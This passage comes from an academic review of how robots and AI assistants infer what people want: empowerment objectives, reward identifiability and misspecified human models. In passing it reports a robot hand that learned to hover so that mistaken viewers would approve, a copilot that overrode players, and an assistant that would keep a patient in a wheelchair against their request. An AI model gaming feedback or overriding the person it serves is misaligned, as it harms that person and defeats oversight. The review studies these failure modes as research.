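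The results suggest that a program can preserve a person's intent across new layouts from very little data. But the study tested just four tasks, and the arm could only pick up, move and place things. The answers could be checked because the demonstrators had a definite task in mind. This also means the study didn't test people who were making up their minds as they went.

### How much rationality remains

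Defenders of reward functions can reply that these models still depend on the assumption they were meant to replace. Zhu and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues assume that every action is noisily rational for the intention active at the time. Zandonati and colleagues apply the noisy-rationality formula twice, to the choice of strategy and to its execution. Defenders can also rewrite either model as a single reward function by adding the active intention, or a list of completed subgoals, to the state.

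Switching models escape this reply in part. They assume that people are roughly rational in pursuing an intention, but they don't assume that people are rational about when to drop it, because the switching table or network only records regularities in the data. Their weakness is that a change of intention can easily explain any odd step. If someone turns back from a door they wrongly believe is locked, the model may infer that they no longer want to go through it. A model of false beliefs, like the one that Reddy and colleagues built for Lunar Lander, would keep the goal and explain the turn back by the mistaken belief.

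The reply also applies to *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, and its robot results support the defenders, since performance collapsed without the test of rationality. As with other rational models, if a demonstrator goes round an obstacle that isn't there, the robot may mistake the detour for a subgoal. The method does change the form of the hypothesis, from a reward function to a program. A reward function can represent order and constraints once someone has put the right history into the state, but the program identifies which parts of the history matter, so the designer doesn't have to list them beforehand.

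Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept much of the reply. They favour models in which people make sensible use of limited time and attention, but they object to putting everything a person values on one scale. Bratman also connects planning to the limits of human thought. Sticking with the northern exit saves the effort of deciding again, and a defender of fixed rewards could subtract that effort from the reward. The commitment experiments are therefore evidence against a reward that covers only the journey, but they do not rule out one that also covers the effort of thinking.

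The reply doesn't apply to role norms, because they concern what the machine should do, not how people choose. For the same reason, they can't replace a model of the person. A rule that cars give way at crossings specifies how a car should treat a pedestrian whose wishes it doesn't know, but the car still has to predict when the pedestrian will step into the road. An assistant that follows the norms of its role also has to work out what the person is trying to do before it can help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it a structured model of human decision-making for that purpose. No robot in the switching or program studies used such a model while working alongside a person.

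## The case for predicting or helping people without inferring a reward

A car can often predict when a pedestrian will step into the road without inferring why. Some researchers therefore skip inferring intent. To predict people's movements, they train a program directly on recordings of what people did. To help someone, they have the machine make many things easier for the person to do, so that it doesn't have to infer which one they want.

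### Learning a forecast from recordings

A direct predictor is a function, usually a neural network, that takes what the machine can observe and predicts what the person will do. The inputs might be everyone's movement over the last few seconds, a map and the machine's own plan, and the output is the person's path over the next few seconds. The designer trains the network on many recorded situations, adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions were from what people did next.

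The choice of loss matters because people in the same situation do different things. Suppose half the people who approach a pillar pass one metre to the left of its centre and half pass one metre to the right. If the network must predict a single position and the loss is the squared distance, predicting the left side gives a loss of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Predicting the centre always gives a loss of 1. Training therefore pushes the network towards predicting a path straight into the pillar, which nobody takes.

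A network can avoid this by giving several candidate paths with a probability for each, and the designer can then use a different loss:

loss = −log P(path the person took)

When both sides are equally likely, a forecast of 50 per cent for each has an average loss of 0.69, while a forecast of 90 per cent for one and 10 per cent for the other has an average loss of 1.20. The network's average loss is lowest when its forecast matches the true frequencies, so a robot that uses the forecast can prepare for both sides.

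Such a network doesn't need a list of intents, so it could avoid the mistake about the pedestrian who stands at the kerb waiting for a gap. If the inputs include the traffic and the recordings include people who waited, it can learn how often someone who has been standing still steps out when a gap opens. But the designer has to choose the inputs, and the network may be unreliable in situations that the recordings don't cover.

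### Merging in front of another driver

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared a direct predictor with a reward-based one in a simulated driving task. A robot car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, ahead of a human driver, and trucks block the middle and right lanes further on. To do well, the robot has to move into the left lane in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room. If it waits for the driver to pass, it loses progress.

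The reward-based model assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as forward progress and distance from other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights. The direct predictor, which the researchers call a black box, is a small neural network. It takes the recent movements of both cars, their current states and the robot's plan, and predicts the driver's plan. A third method has no model of the driver and learns the robot's actions by trial and error.

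The researchers used a programmed driver instead of real people. The driver fitted the reward-based model exactly, so their first comparison shows how much such a model could help at best. They first trained both predictors on recordings of the driver alone on the road, then added recordings in which the robot drove past at a constant speed.

With the reward-based model, the robot could merge in front of the driver from the start and improved with more data, but with the black box it never learned to merge there. After the first stage of training, the two predictors made very similar forecasts, but their forecasts changed differently with the robot's plan. The reward-based model included a reward for avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the driver would slow down if the robot moved over. The black box's initial training data didn't show the driver reacting to another car, so it predicted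 much the same behaviour whatever the robot did. The later recordings contained only mild reactions, and the network didn't extrapolate from them to stronger ones.

The black-box predictor improved only when the researchers added recordings of the robot following the best possible plan, which a real designer wouldn't know in advance. They write that it then matched the reward-based model using about ten times as much data, although they also say that the robot using it still waited, on average, for the driver to pass. The trial-and-error method used several orders of magnitude more data than either predictor and performed far worse.

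Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways that broke the reward-based model's assumptions. For example, one driver had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. At first, the reward-based model did better than the black box with all of them. Given recordings from well-chosen plans, the black box matched it in most cases but didn't surpass it.

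That happened because the reward-based model wrongly expected the aggressive driver to slow down, so the robot merged. The robot was planning only a few steps ahead, and the merge happened to earn it more reward over the whole drive than it would have earned with a correct forecast. This is weak evidence for using the model near real drivers, since the same error could cause a crash on another road. The reward-based model also tended to do better when the researchers trained both predictors on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones, but some of those drivers were slower and so easier to merge in front of.

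Swamy and colleagues conclude that their results don't settle which kind of model to use. They expect black-box models to overtake reward-based ones in general, given enough data of the right kind, and they suggest combining the two. How much an accurate forecast matters also depends on the task. In an earlier version of the study, the robot came up behind a driver to make them move out of the way, and almost any forecast, right or wrong, led it to the correct plan.

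### What larger models change

Predictors now have far more data to learn from. Gammelli and colleagues describe the rise of "world models", which learn from images and video, often internet-scale, to predict how a scene will develop. This weakens the argument that reward functions make up for scarce data.

Internet video may not help as much with the merge. The black-box model failed there because its recordings lacked strong reactions to the robot, and more recordings of the same kind made no difference. Internet video shows people reacting to one another and to ordinary cars, which may be close enough for a robot car that drives like a person. It probably contains far fewer examples of people responding to a robot arm or a small drone.

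A large predictor can also be useful for deciding when to help. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that suggests code to a programmer. The assistant is meant to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To find those points, they used a pretrained language model to calculate the probability of each successive piece of code that people had written. The assistant learned to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold.

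Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product is 0.65 after three pieces and 0.19 after four, so the assistant learns to suggest three and leave the fourth to the programmer. The robot arm built by Javdani and colleagues did something similar when it moved forward while all three objects still lay ahead.

In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a comparison system 78 per cent of the time (p = 0.015). It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31 per cent more often. Its training used no human ratings or explicit guess about what the programmer wanted. But the language model's forecast already reflects what programmers usually do, so someone with an unusual aim may get confident suggestions for a more common one. A robot using this method would also need a forecast of people's movements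 as good as a language model's forecast of code.

### Keeping options open

Ellis and colleagues derive their method from empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect what happens. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005, and Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used it to train machines that assist people. For a person in state s who is about to take T actions,

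E(s) = max I(actions; state after T steps | s)

I is again mutual information, which here measures how much the person's actions reveal about the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. A second door to the same room does not increase E, because it leads to no new outcome.

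Suppose a patient in a powered wheelchair is in a room with a box blocking the door. Within the next minute they can reach two places, the window and the sink, so their empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If a robot moves the box, they can also reach six places outside the room, and their empowerment rises to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. This helps the patient whether they want to go to the lounge or the bathroom. The robot also has a reason not to leave the box in front of the window, because that would cut the number of places to seven and the empowerment to 2.8 bits. A robot that wrongly guessed that the patient wanted water might have filled a glass at the sink and left the door blocked.

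Du and colleagues tested this on a grid where a simulated person wanted to reach a square and a robot could move heavy blocks out of the way. In the harder version, the person started in the centre with a block on each side. The table gives results for 100 random goals.

| How the robot helped | Goals reached | Mean steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 2.57 |
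| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inferred the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximised the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knew the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside the block, so the robot got no further evidence of where they were trying to go. A robot that maximised empowerment would have moved the block because it was in the person's way. However, people took nearly twice as many steps with that robot as they did with one that had a short, correct list of goals.

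The researchers also ran a study in which 20 people played Lunar Lander, the landing game that Reddy and colleagues had used, with a software copilot. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so they simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely the endpoints were spread. They compared a copilot that received a small bonus for this spread with one that didn't. Each participant played 50 rounds with each copilot. On average, they landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the copilot that received the bonus and 17 per cent with the other (p < 0.0001).

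People also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher with it, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but that difference wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The study doesn't show that empowerment works without any information about the goal, because although neither copilot had access to the landing site, both earned rewards in training for landing there and kept a record of the player's last 20 inputs. The bonus mostly made the craft slower and steadier.

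### Measuring the influence people actually use

The original measure assumes that people will use their actions in whichever way has the most varied effects. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced it with "effective empowerment", which is based on how the person behaves with the robot present:

effective empowerment = E[Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

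Here E is an average over possible futures, aₜ is the person's action at step t, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later moment. To estimate the information term, they trained a network to tell which later states tend to follow which actions. This works with camera images, where simulating random futures becomes impractical.

Their assistant did about as well as Du and colleagues' assistant on a grid with two blocks and much better with five or more. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, it scored 91.3 in a cramped layout, compared with 39.2 for an assistant that inferred a reward. But an assistant that acted at random scored 69.3, well above the reward-inferring assistant, whose score is therefore weak evidence of what a better version could achieve. All the people in these tests were simulated.

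Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, greater effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational, which is the same account of choice that reward inference uses, and that they could eventually reach any state. It also assumes that the person's reward is drawn uniformly from all possible rewards, so that no state is more likely to matter than another. People care more about some outcomes than others, so the guarantee is of limited use in a real kitchen.

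### When the person has already decided

The patient comes back from the lounge and wants the robot to lift them into bed. In the chair they can reach eight places in the next minute, so their empowerment is 3 bits. In bed they can only stay where they are, so it is 0. A robot that maximises empowerment over that minute will leave them in the chair.

The designer could also give the robot 1 point for doing what the patient asks and multiply empowerment by a weight c. Lifting the patient then scores 1 and leaving them in the chair scores 3c, so the robot lifts the patient only if c is below a third. Du and colleagues found that their copilot needed a similar balance. When they set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, and sometimes prevented landing.

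Myers and colleagues give the example of a family whose decision to have a child leaves them with fewer choices of holiday. If Bratman is right about plans, such cases are common, because someone with a settled plan may have no use for the options the robot is protecting. Effective empowerment doesn't solve the problem either. If a person always does the same thing in a given situation, their action carries no information, so their effective empowerment there is zero whatever the robot does.

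An option can also be worthless from the start. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can unlock one of two things for a person with three steps to act. The first is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person could want. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second lets the person reach any of four goals. They can choose which goal to reach and when, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment unlocks the switches because they allow more histories.

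Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting attainable goals instead. For each goal g that a person might have, the robot estimates C(g), the probability that they would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Their power is then

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more than doubtful ones. At ζ = 2 and with no discount, four goals that the person can reach for certain are worth 2 bits, and four that they can reach half the time are worth 0. The board of switches adds nothing to this sum. The proposal is theoretical so far, and it brings back part of what empowerment was meant to avoid. The robot doesn't have to infer which goal a person has, but it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one.

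Helping one person can also hinder another, as when the robot moves the box from the patient's door to a neighbour's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to maximise one simulated person's effective empowerment on grids that also contained a bystander. In 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

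### When the machine changes what people do

The main objection to learned forecasts is that people respond to the machine that uses the forecasts. If pedestrians discovered that self-driving cars always stop and began to step out in front of them, a network trained on recordings of human drivers would underestimate how often this happens. Errors can also build up, because a bad forecast leads the machine into situations that the recordings don't cover. Swamy and colleagues cite a result that a predictor with an average error of ε on its test data can have errors of the order of εT² over T steps, so doubling the number of steps could make the errors four times as large.

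Repeatedly recording what happens when the machine acts and retraining the network doesn't always solve this problem. It failed when Swamy and colleagues tried it with the merge. The robot initially predicted that the driver wouldn't make room, so it never tried to merge. The new recordings therefore contained no examples of the driver making room, and the forecast stayed the same.

The robot could solve this problem by trying manoeuvres that look bad according to its forecast, but that is a dangerous way to learn about real drivers. Swamy and colleagues suggest using recordings of people merging in front of each other, if the robot's best plan resembles what people do. Empowerment methods partly avoid the problem because the assistant learns while it works with the person. For instance, the Lunar Lander copilots kept adjusting to each participant. But a patient in a wheelchair can't safely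 crash dozens of times while the software learns, as a player can.

Defenders of direct prediction can also reply that reward-based models need the right assumptions about how people react. The reward-based model in the merge study assumed the driver knew the robot's plan in advance. It started well because the first recordings happened to make it give some weight to avoiding collisions. Swamy and colleagues accept that with a different starting point, and no reactions in the recordings, it would have done no better than the black-box model. Even letting it collect its own data might not have fixed that.

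## Can behaviour alone reveal what a person wants?

A machine that had recorded what a person does in every situation, and could predict them perfectly, might still be unable to infer what they want, for three reasons. First, many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so the machine can't identify the right one even with an exact model of how the person turns a reward into actions. Second, without that model, it can't separate what the person wants from what they do by mistake. Third, a small error in the model may lead the machine to infer a reward that is badly wrong.

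### Different rewards, same behaviour

In 2000, Ng and Russell noted that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it can explain anything a perfectly rational person does. Their method picked the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, but the behaviour itself gives no reason to think that reward is the right one.

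The noisily rational formula rules out the all-zero reward, because someone who cared about nothing would act at random. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found that two ambiguities remain, even for an observer who has unlimited data and knows β.

One is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

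to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Suppose Φ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The new reward pays the person 4.5 for entering the kitchen, then charges 0.5 for every further moment there and 5 for leaving. Someone who goes in and straight out again gains 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, and so does anyone else who starts outside, whatever they do. Their behaviour therefore stays the same.

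This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, even if someone moves the walls, but it can matter when a robot adopts the reward as its own and discounts the future differently. At a discount factor of 0.8, going into the kitchen and straight back out gains 4.5 − 0.8 × 5 = 0.5, so the robot has a reason to keep doing it.

The other ambiguity concerns actions with uncertain results. Behaviour reveals the average value of an action, but not the value of each possible outcome. Suppose someone chooses between the stairs, worth 0, and a lift that sometimes gets stuck. They know how often this happens, and β is 1. The table gives three invented reward functions.

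| Value of a normal lift ride | Value of getting stuck | Takes the lift if it sticks one time in ten | Takes the lift if it sticks half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −8 | 73% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 0 | 10 | 73% | 99% |

The three rewards make identical predictions in a building where the lift sticks one time in ten, so a machine can use any of them there, but they disagree completely in a building where it sticks half the time. Skalse and colleagues proved that whenever the odds of the outcomes change, some reward will fit all the old behaviour and also match whatever values one chooses for the actions in the new setting. A designer can avoid the problem by making the reward depend only on the state and the action, but then a flat value of 1 for taking the lift, whether or not it sticks, would be wrong for anyone who hates getting stuck.

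Watching the same person in both buildings would show which row describes them. If they take the lift 73 per cent of the time in one and 5 per cent in the other, only the first row fits. So the machine needs observations from settings where the rows predict different behaviour, and more observations from the first building alone would not be enough.

Asking people to compare short stretches of behaviour can reveal more than watching them. If their answers follow the noisily rational formula, enough answers determine the reward for every step that can happen. Perfectly consistent answers would reveal less, because occasional slips show how strong a preference is, as with the film viewer who still sometimes chose comedies. Without slips, the answers might show that someone prefers tea to water and water to coffee, but not whether they would swap the water for an even chance of tea or coffee.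 Combining several kinds of evidence, as Jeon and colleagues propose, helps when each kind leaves different things about the reward unknown. According to Skalse and colleagues, most kinds appear to leave similar things unknown in a single environment.

A bias can also remove ambiguity if the observer knows about it. Besides the short-sighted walker, Chan and colleagues give the example of an optimist who reveals which of two rewards is larger by risking a fall into a hole to reach it.

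### Telling wants from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer who knows nothing about a person's planner can learn nothing about their reward from behaviour, because any reward fits any behaviour with the right planner. The planner is the process that turns the person's reward into behaviour.

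Suppose someone drinks tea every morning and never coffee. They may want tea and choose what they want. They may want coffee but always choose what they want least. Or they may want nothing and drink tea out of habit. All three explanations predict tea every morning, so the behaviour alone can't show which is correct.

The same construction works for any behaviour, however complicated. A rational planner reproduces the behaviour if the reward function is the one mentioned earlier, which gives a point for each action the person takes and nothing for any other. A planner that chooses the action with the lowest reward does the same if the sign of that reward function is reversed. In the habit explanation, every reward is zero and the planner is a list of what the person does.

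The noisily rational formula has this symmetry too. For a single choice, it makes the same predictions with β = 3 and one set of values as with β = −3 and the opposite values. Designers rule out the negative β by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible, but they could not have learned this from behaviour.

A drone that only has to avoid the tea drinker can use any of the three explanations. A robot that makes breakfast should serve tea if the first is right and coffee if the second is; if the third is right, the choice doesn't matter. Watching the person in more situations helped with the lifts, but watching them in more kitchens won't help here, because each explanation already accounts for what they do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the robot adopts, its loss under some reward that fits the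 behaviour is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

One could object that the perverse coffee lover is far-fetched and that a machine should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

Any program that produces a planner and a reward can produce the person's policy with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The habit explanation is that program plus a line setting the reward to zero, and the other two constructions add only a few lines, so all three are about as short as an explanation can be. The true explanation also has an opposite, which reverses both the planner and the reward and is only two minus signs longer. Counting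 running time as well as length doesn't rule these explanations out. The habit explanation, for example, runs about as fast as the policy.

A weak point in the argument is that program length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the highest number take few symbols. Ordinary programming languages meet this requirement.

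Even a few symbols can matter, though, because in the usual form of this prior each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. If the two minus signs add 20 bits, the true explanation could be about a million times as probable as its opposite. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it would happen only if the language favoured the true explanation to begin with. A program that picks the option with the lowest number describes a sensible person if the numbers are penalties and a perverse one if they are rewards, and its length is the same either way. Choosing a language that favours the sensible reading amounts to assuming that people are sensible.

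Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the three constructions, so that simplicity would count against it. Their main reason is that separating wants from mistakes takes information that isn't in the behaviour. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and an explanation has to say how much of each price reflects this bias. People's judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and some people change their minds when they hear an argument. These points are suggestive, but they don't rule out a short, accurate explanation. Even without the conjecture, simplicity doesn't single out the true explanation in a neutral language.

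Observing how a person reaches a decision might reveal more about what they want than observing the decision itself. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a hand that only one possible pair of cards can beat. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both are consistent with her call. If an observer could see that she calculated her chances from the cards and not from Bob's manner, the first explanation would be more plausible. But the observer would have to know which part of her thinking was about the cards, which is hard to establish in a human brain.

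People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. The maze experiments by Baker and colleagues suggest one such assumption, since participants expected the dots to take efficient routes.

### An attempt to learn the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether weaker assumptions would be enough. They simulated 12 types of people walking round small grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some types were rational, while others were short-sighted, misjudged the risk of slipping or discounted the future inconsistently. Half of the types also acted with some randomness. The researchers used a neural network as the planner, which took a map and a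 reward and produced a policy. They adjusted the network and the rewards until the policy matched the simulated behaviour.

Every version assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar grids. One version also had the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 grids. Another assumed that people are nearly rational, so the researchers first trained the network to imitate a rational person. The table shows the reward a machine earned by acting on what it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the 12 types.

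| What the machine assumed about the planner | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from data, starting close to rational | 86.4% |
| Learned from data, with most rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned from data, with neither | 2.6% |

The version in the last row predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of a rational person's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started close to rational. But it earned the same 2.6 per cent whichever type of person it had observed. That would happen if the network had learned to ignore the reward, as in the habit explanation. If the researchers had tested only predictions, they would have chosen the model that had learned least about what people wanted.

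The network also planned poorly. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation for a rational person, the reward earned after observing such a person rose from about 87 to 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from poor planning was much larger than the benefit of learning biases, but their results support this only for people who act without noise. The exact calculation did badly with most of the noisy types, and its average over all 12 types was 71.9 per cent, well below the averages of the two successful learned versions.

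### When a small error stays small

Most designers assume a planner and hope that it is close enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much an error in the planner affects the inferred reward. They set aside the ambiguities described above by assuming that the correct planner would identify a single reward. They measured the planner's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the person's actions, where p is the probability of an action under the person's real policy and q is its probability under the machine's model. The divergence is zero when p and q are always equal.

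The first theorem is a negative result for actions that vary continuously, such as pushes on a joystick. For any recorded actions and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person whose policy stays within that divergence of the machine's model in every situation, but whose reward is far from the one the machine infers.

The proof gives the person a quirk at exactly the recorded actions. Suppose people usually push right when they want to go right. One person wants to go left, but is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to push the joystick into a tiny range on the far right, a trillionth of its travel wide. The quirk accounts for about 0.1 per cent of their pushes, so the divergence is only about 0.02. But if the one recorded push falls in that range, the machine infers that they want to go right.

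In the published theorem, the squared error in the reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The proof supports only a quarter of that squared distance, because an estimate in the middle of the range is never more than half the range from the truth. Either way, the error is unbounded if the range of possible rewards is unbounded. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because a real person's quirks would have to coincide with what the machine happened to record.

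Their second theorem gives a limit:

average of (θ̂ − θ\*)² ≤ (2/c) × expected divergence

Here θ\* is the true reward, θ̂ is the inferred one, and the expected divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. The theorem requires strong log-concavity, which means that for every action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against the reward, curves downwards everywhere. The minimum curvature is c.

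This means that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple case that breaks the condition. On a small grid, going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could have either a low or a high reward, and a slight error in the planner could switch the estimate from one to the other.

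With unlimited data, the limit can be derived as follows. The machine chooses the reward that makes the observed actions most probable under its model. Because of the curvature, the average log-probability of those actions is lower at the true reward than at the chosen one by at least (c/2)(θ̂ − θ\*)². No reward can give the actions a higher average log-probability than the person's real policy does, and at the true reward the model's average is below that policy's by exactly the divergence. So (c/2)(θ̂ − θ\*)² can't exceed the divergence. The published theorem assumes log-concavity for both the person and the machine's model, but this argument needs it only for the model, where a designer can check it.

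The limit may still be too loose to be useful. In a single choice between two options at β = 1, where θ is the difference in their values, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. If θ lies between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2, and a divergence of 0.01 limits the squared error to about 0.1. If θ can be anywhere from −7 to 7, c is about 0.0009, and the same divergence limits the squared error only to about 22. The limit loosens for the same reason that flawless choices were uninformative earlier. The theorem also leaves out the additional error from estimating with a small sample.

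Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the divergence for people who misjudge how the world works or discount the future too steeply. These limits grow in proportion to the bias, but they are far looser. With the settings from their grid test (five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98), a total error of 0.1 in a person's beliefs about where a move leads gives a limit of 7,500 on the divergence. The reward in that test was between 1 and 4, so its squared error couldn't exceed 9 anyway.

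The experiments are more encouraging, because in every one a small divergence came with a small error in the inferred reward. On three grids, simulated people either underestimated the risk of slipping or were short-sighted, and the machine had to infer how much they valued the goal. In Lunar Lander, it had to infer where the landing pad was from simulated players who misjudged their engines or were still learning.

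For a test with human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. They then gave the machine a series of models that mixed a near-optimal player with the imitation in different proportions. The more of the imitation a model contained, the smaller the error in the inferred position of the pad. This is limited evidence because the network was used in place of the people, the machine had to infer only one number, and every step in the series moved the model directly towards the correct one. In practice, a designer who improves a model of people in one respect may make it worse in another.

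The results are consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that assuming noisy rationality can be worse than making no inference. A strong systematic bias makes the divergence large, and the theorem then allows a large error in the reward.

### Correcting for what a person believes

People also give feedback on behaviour they have misperceived. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball because people watching on video approved, thinking it had grasped the ball. With a model of the viewers' beliefs, the machine could interpret their approval as support for grasping rather than hovering.

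The model calculates a person's rating of what they see by multiplying how strongly they believe each feature is present by how much they value it, then adding up the results. The true value of what happened is the same sum with the real features in place of the believed ones. The machine is given both the believed and the real features and has to infer how much the person values each one.

Suppose the features are grasping the ball and scratching it. A person sees the hovering hand, believes it has grasped the ball without scratching it, and rates it 5. The machine learns that grasping is worth 5 and that hovering alone earned nothing. It can't learn what a scratch is worth until the person believes there is one. If they later believe the hand has both grasped and scratched the ball, and rate that 2, a scratch must be worth −3. The machine can then evaluate a scratch without a grasp, which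 the person has never seen.

Lang and Forré proved that the ambiguity disappears whenever the machine can build the real features of every possible event by adding and subtracting sets of believed features in this way. The person's beliefs can all be false, as long as they are varied enough and the machine knows them. The machine can also use a less exact model of the person if that model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows and meets the same condition. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large pretrained model, but they haven't tested this.

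The result applies to ratings, which the theory treats as exact numbers, and doesn't extend directly to a pedestrian's movements. It is also still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the model assumes that people give high ratings to what they believe is good. Someone with the opposite values who gave high ratings to what they believed was bad would produce the same numbers.

### Known tasks, stated goals and accepted assumptions

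One practical solution is to watch people carry out tasks whose rewards the experimenter already knows. Reddy and colleagues used such tasks to learn players' false beliefs, and in experiments by Shah and colleagues, the version with known rewards performed best on average. The method assumes that people pursue the task they are given and that they plan the same way afterwards. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption strong, because people may have special rules of thumb for particular tasks.

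A machine can also ask people what they want. An answer is another piece of behaviour, so the machine has to assume that the person is honest and knows what they want. Most designers would readily assume this for a request such as "pass me the cup". The assumption is less safe for broader values, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

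When neither is possible, the designer has to assume something about how rational people are. Assuming that people tend to choose what they want may be enough for helping someone, but overriding them also requires an assumption about which of their actions are mistakes.

Even the right assumption about a person's rationality wouldn't determine when a machine should stop intervening. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person is less than fully rational, a machine with access to their true reward function can always increase their reward by taking control and acting for them. Their formalism has no term for self-determination, so a designer who wants the machine to let people make some of their own mistakes has to add that separately.

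## Does one reward function hold across contexts?

A reward inferred from what someone does at home is useful at work only if they want the same things there. Defenders of the single reward function expect that people mostly do, while critics expect that what people want often changes with context.

### A wish that no simple reward can express

Someone unloading a dishwasher wants the mugs on one shelf and the glasses on the other, but doesn't mind which goes where. In this invented example, the state records what they are holding and not what is already on the shelves. A reward function then assigns one number to each placement:

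| | Top shelf | Bottom shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Mugs | a | b |
| Glasses | c | d |

The acceptable arrangements score a + d and b + c. The unacceptable ones, with everything on one shelf, score a + c and b + d. The two acceptable scores add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable scores, so no choice of values can make both acceptable arrangements score higher than both unacceptable ones.

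Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used an example with the same structure to prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. If the state is a position on a grid, no such reward captures the task of choosing any direction and always moving in it.

The researchers also drew random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every set-up, some tasks had no Markov reward, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. People's wishes aren't random sets of policies, so these results don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

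Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any one reward working in all of them. This seems to rule out a single reward, but they define a task as a fixed choice or ranking of behaviours, which stays the same even when the same actions lead somewhere else. A defender of a single reward would say that someone walking to a shop still has the same goal when the streets change and they have to take different turns.

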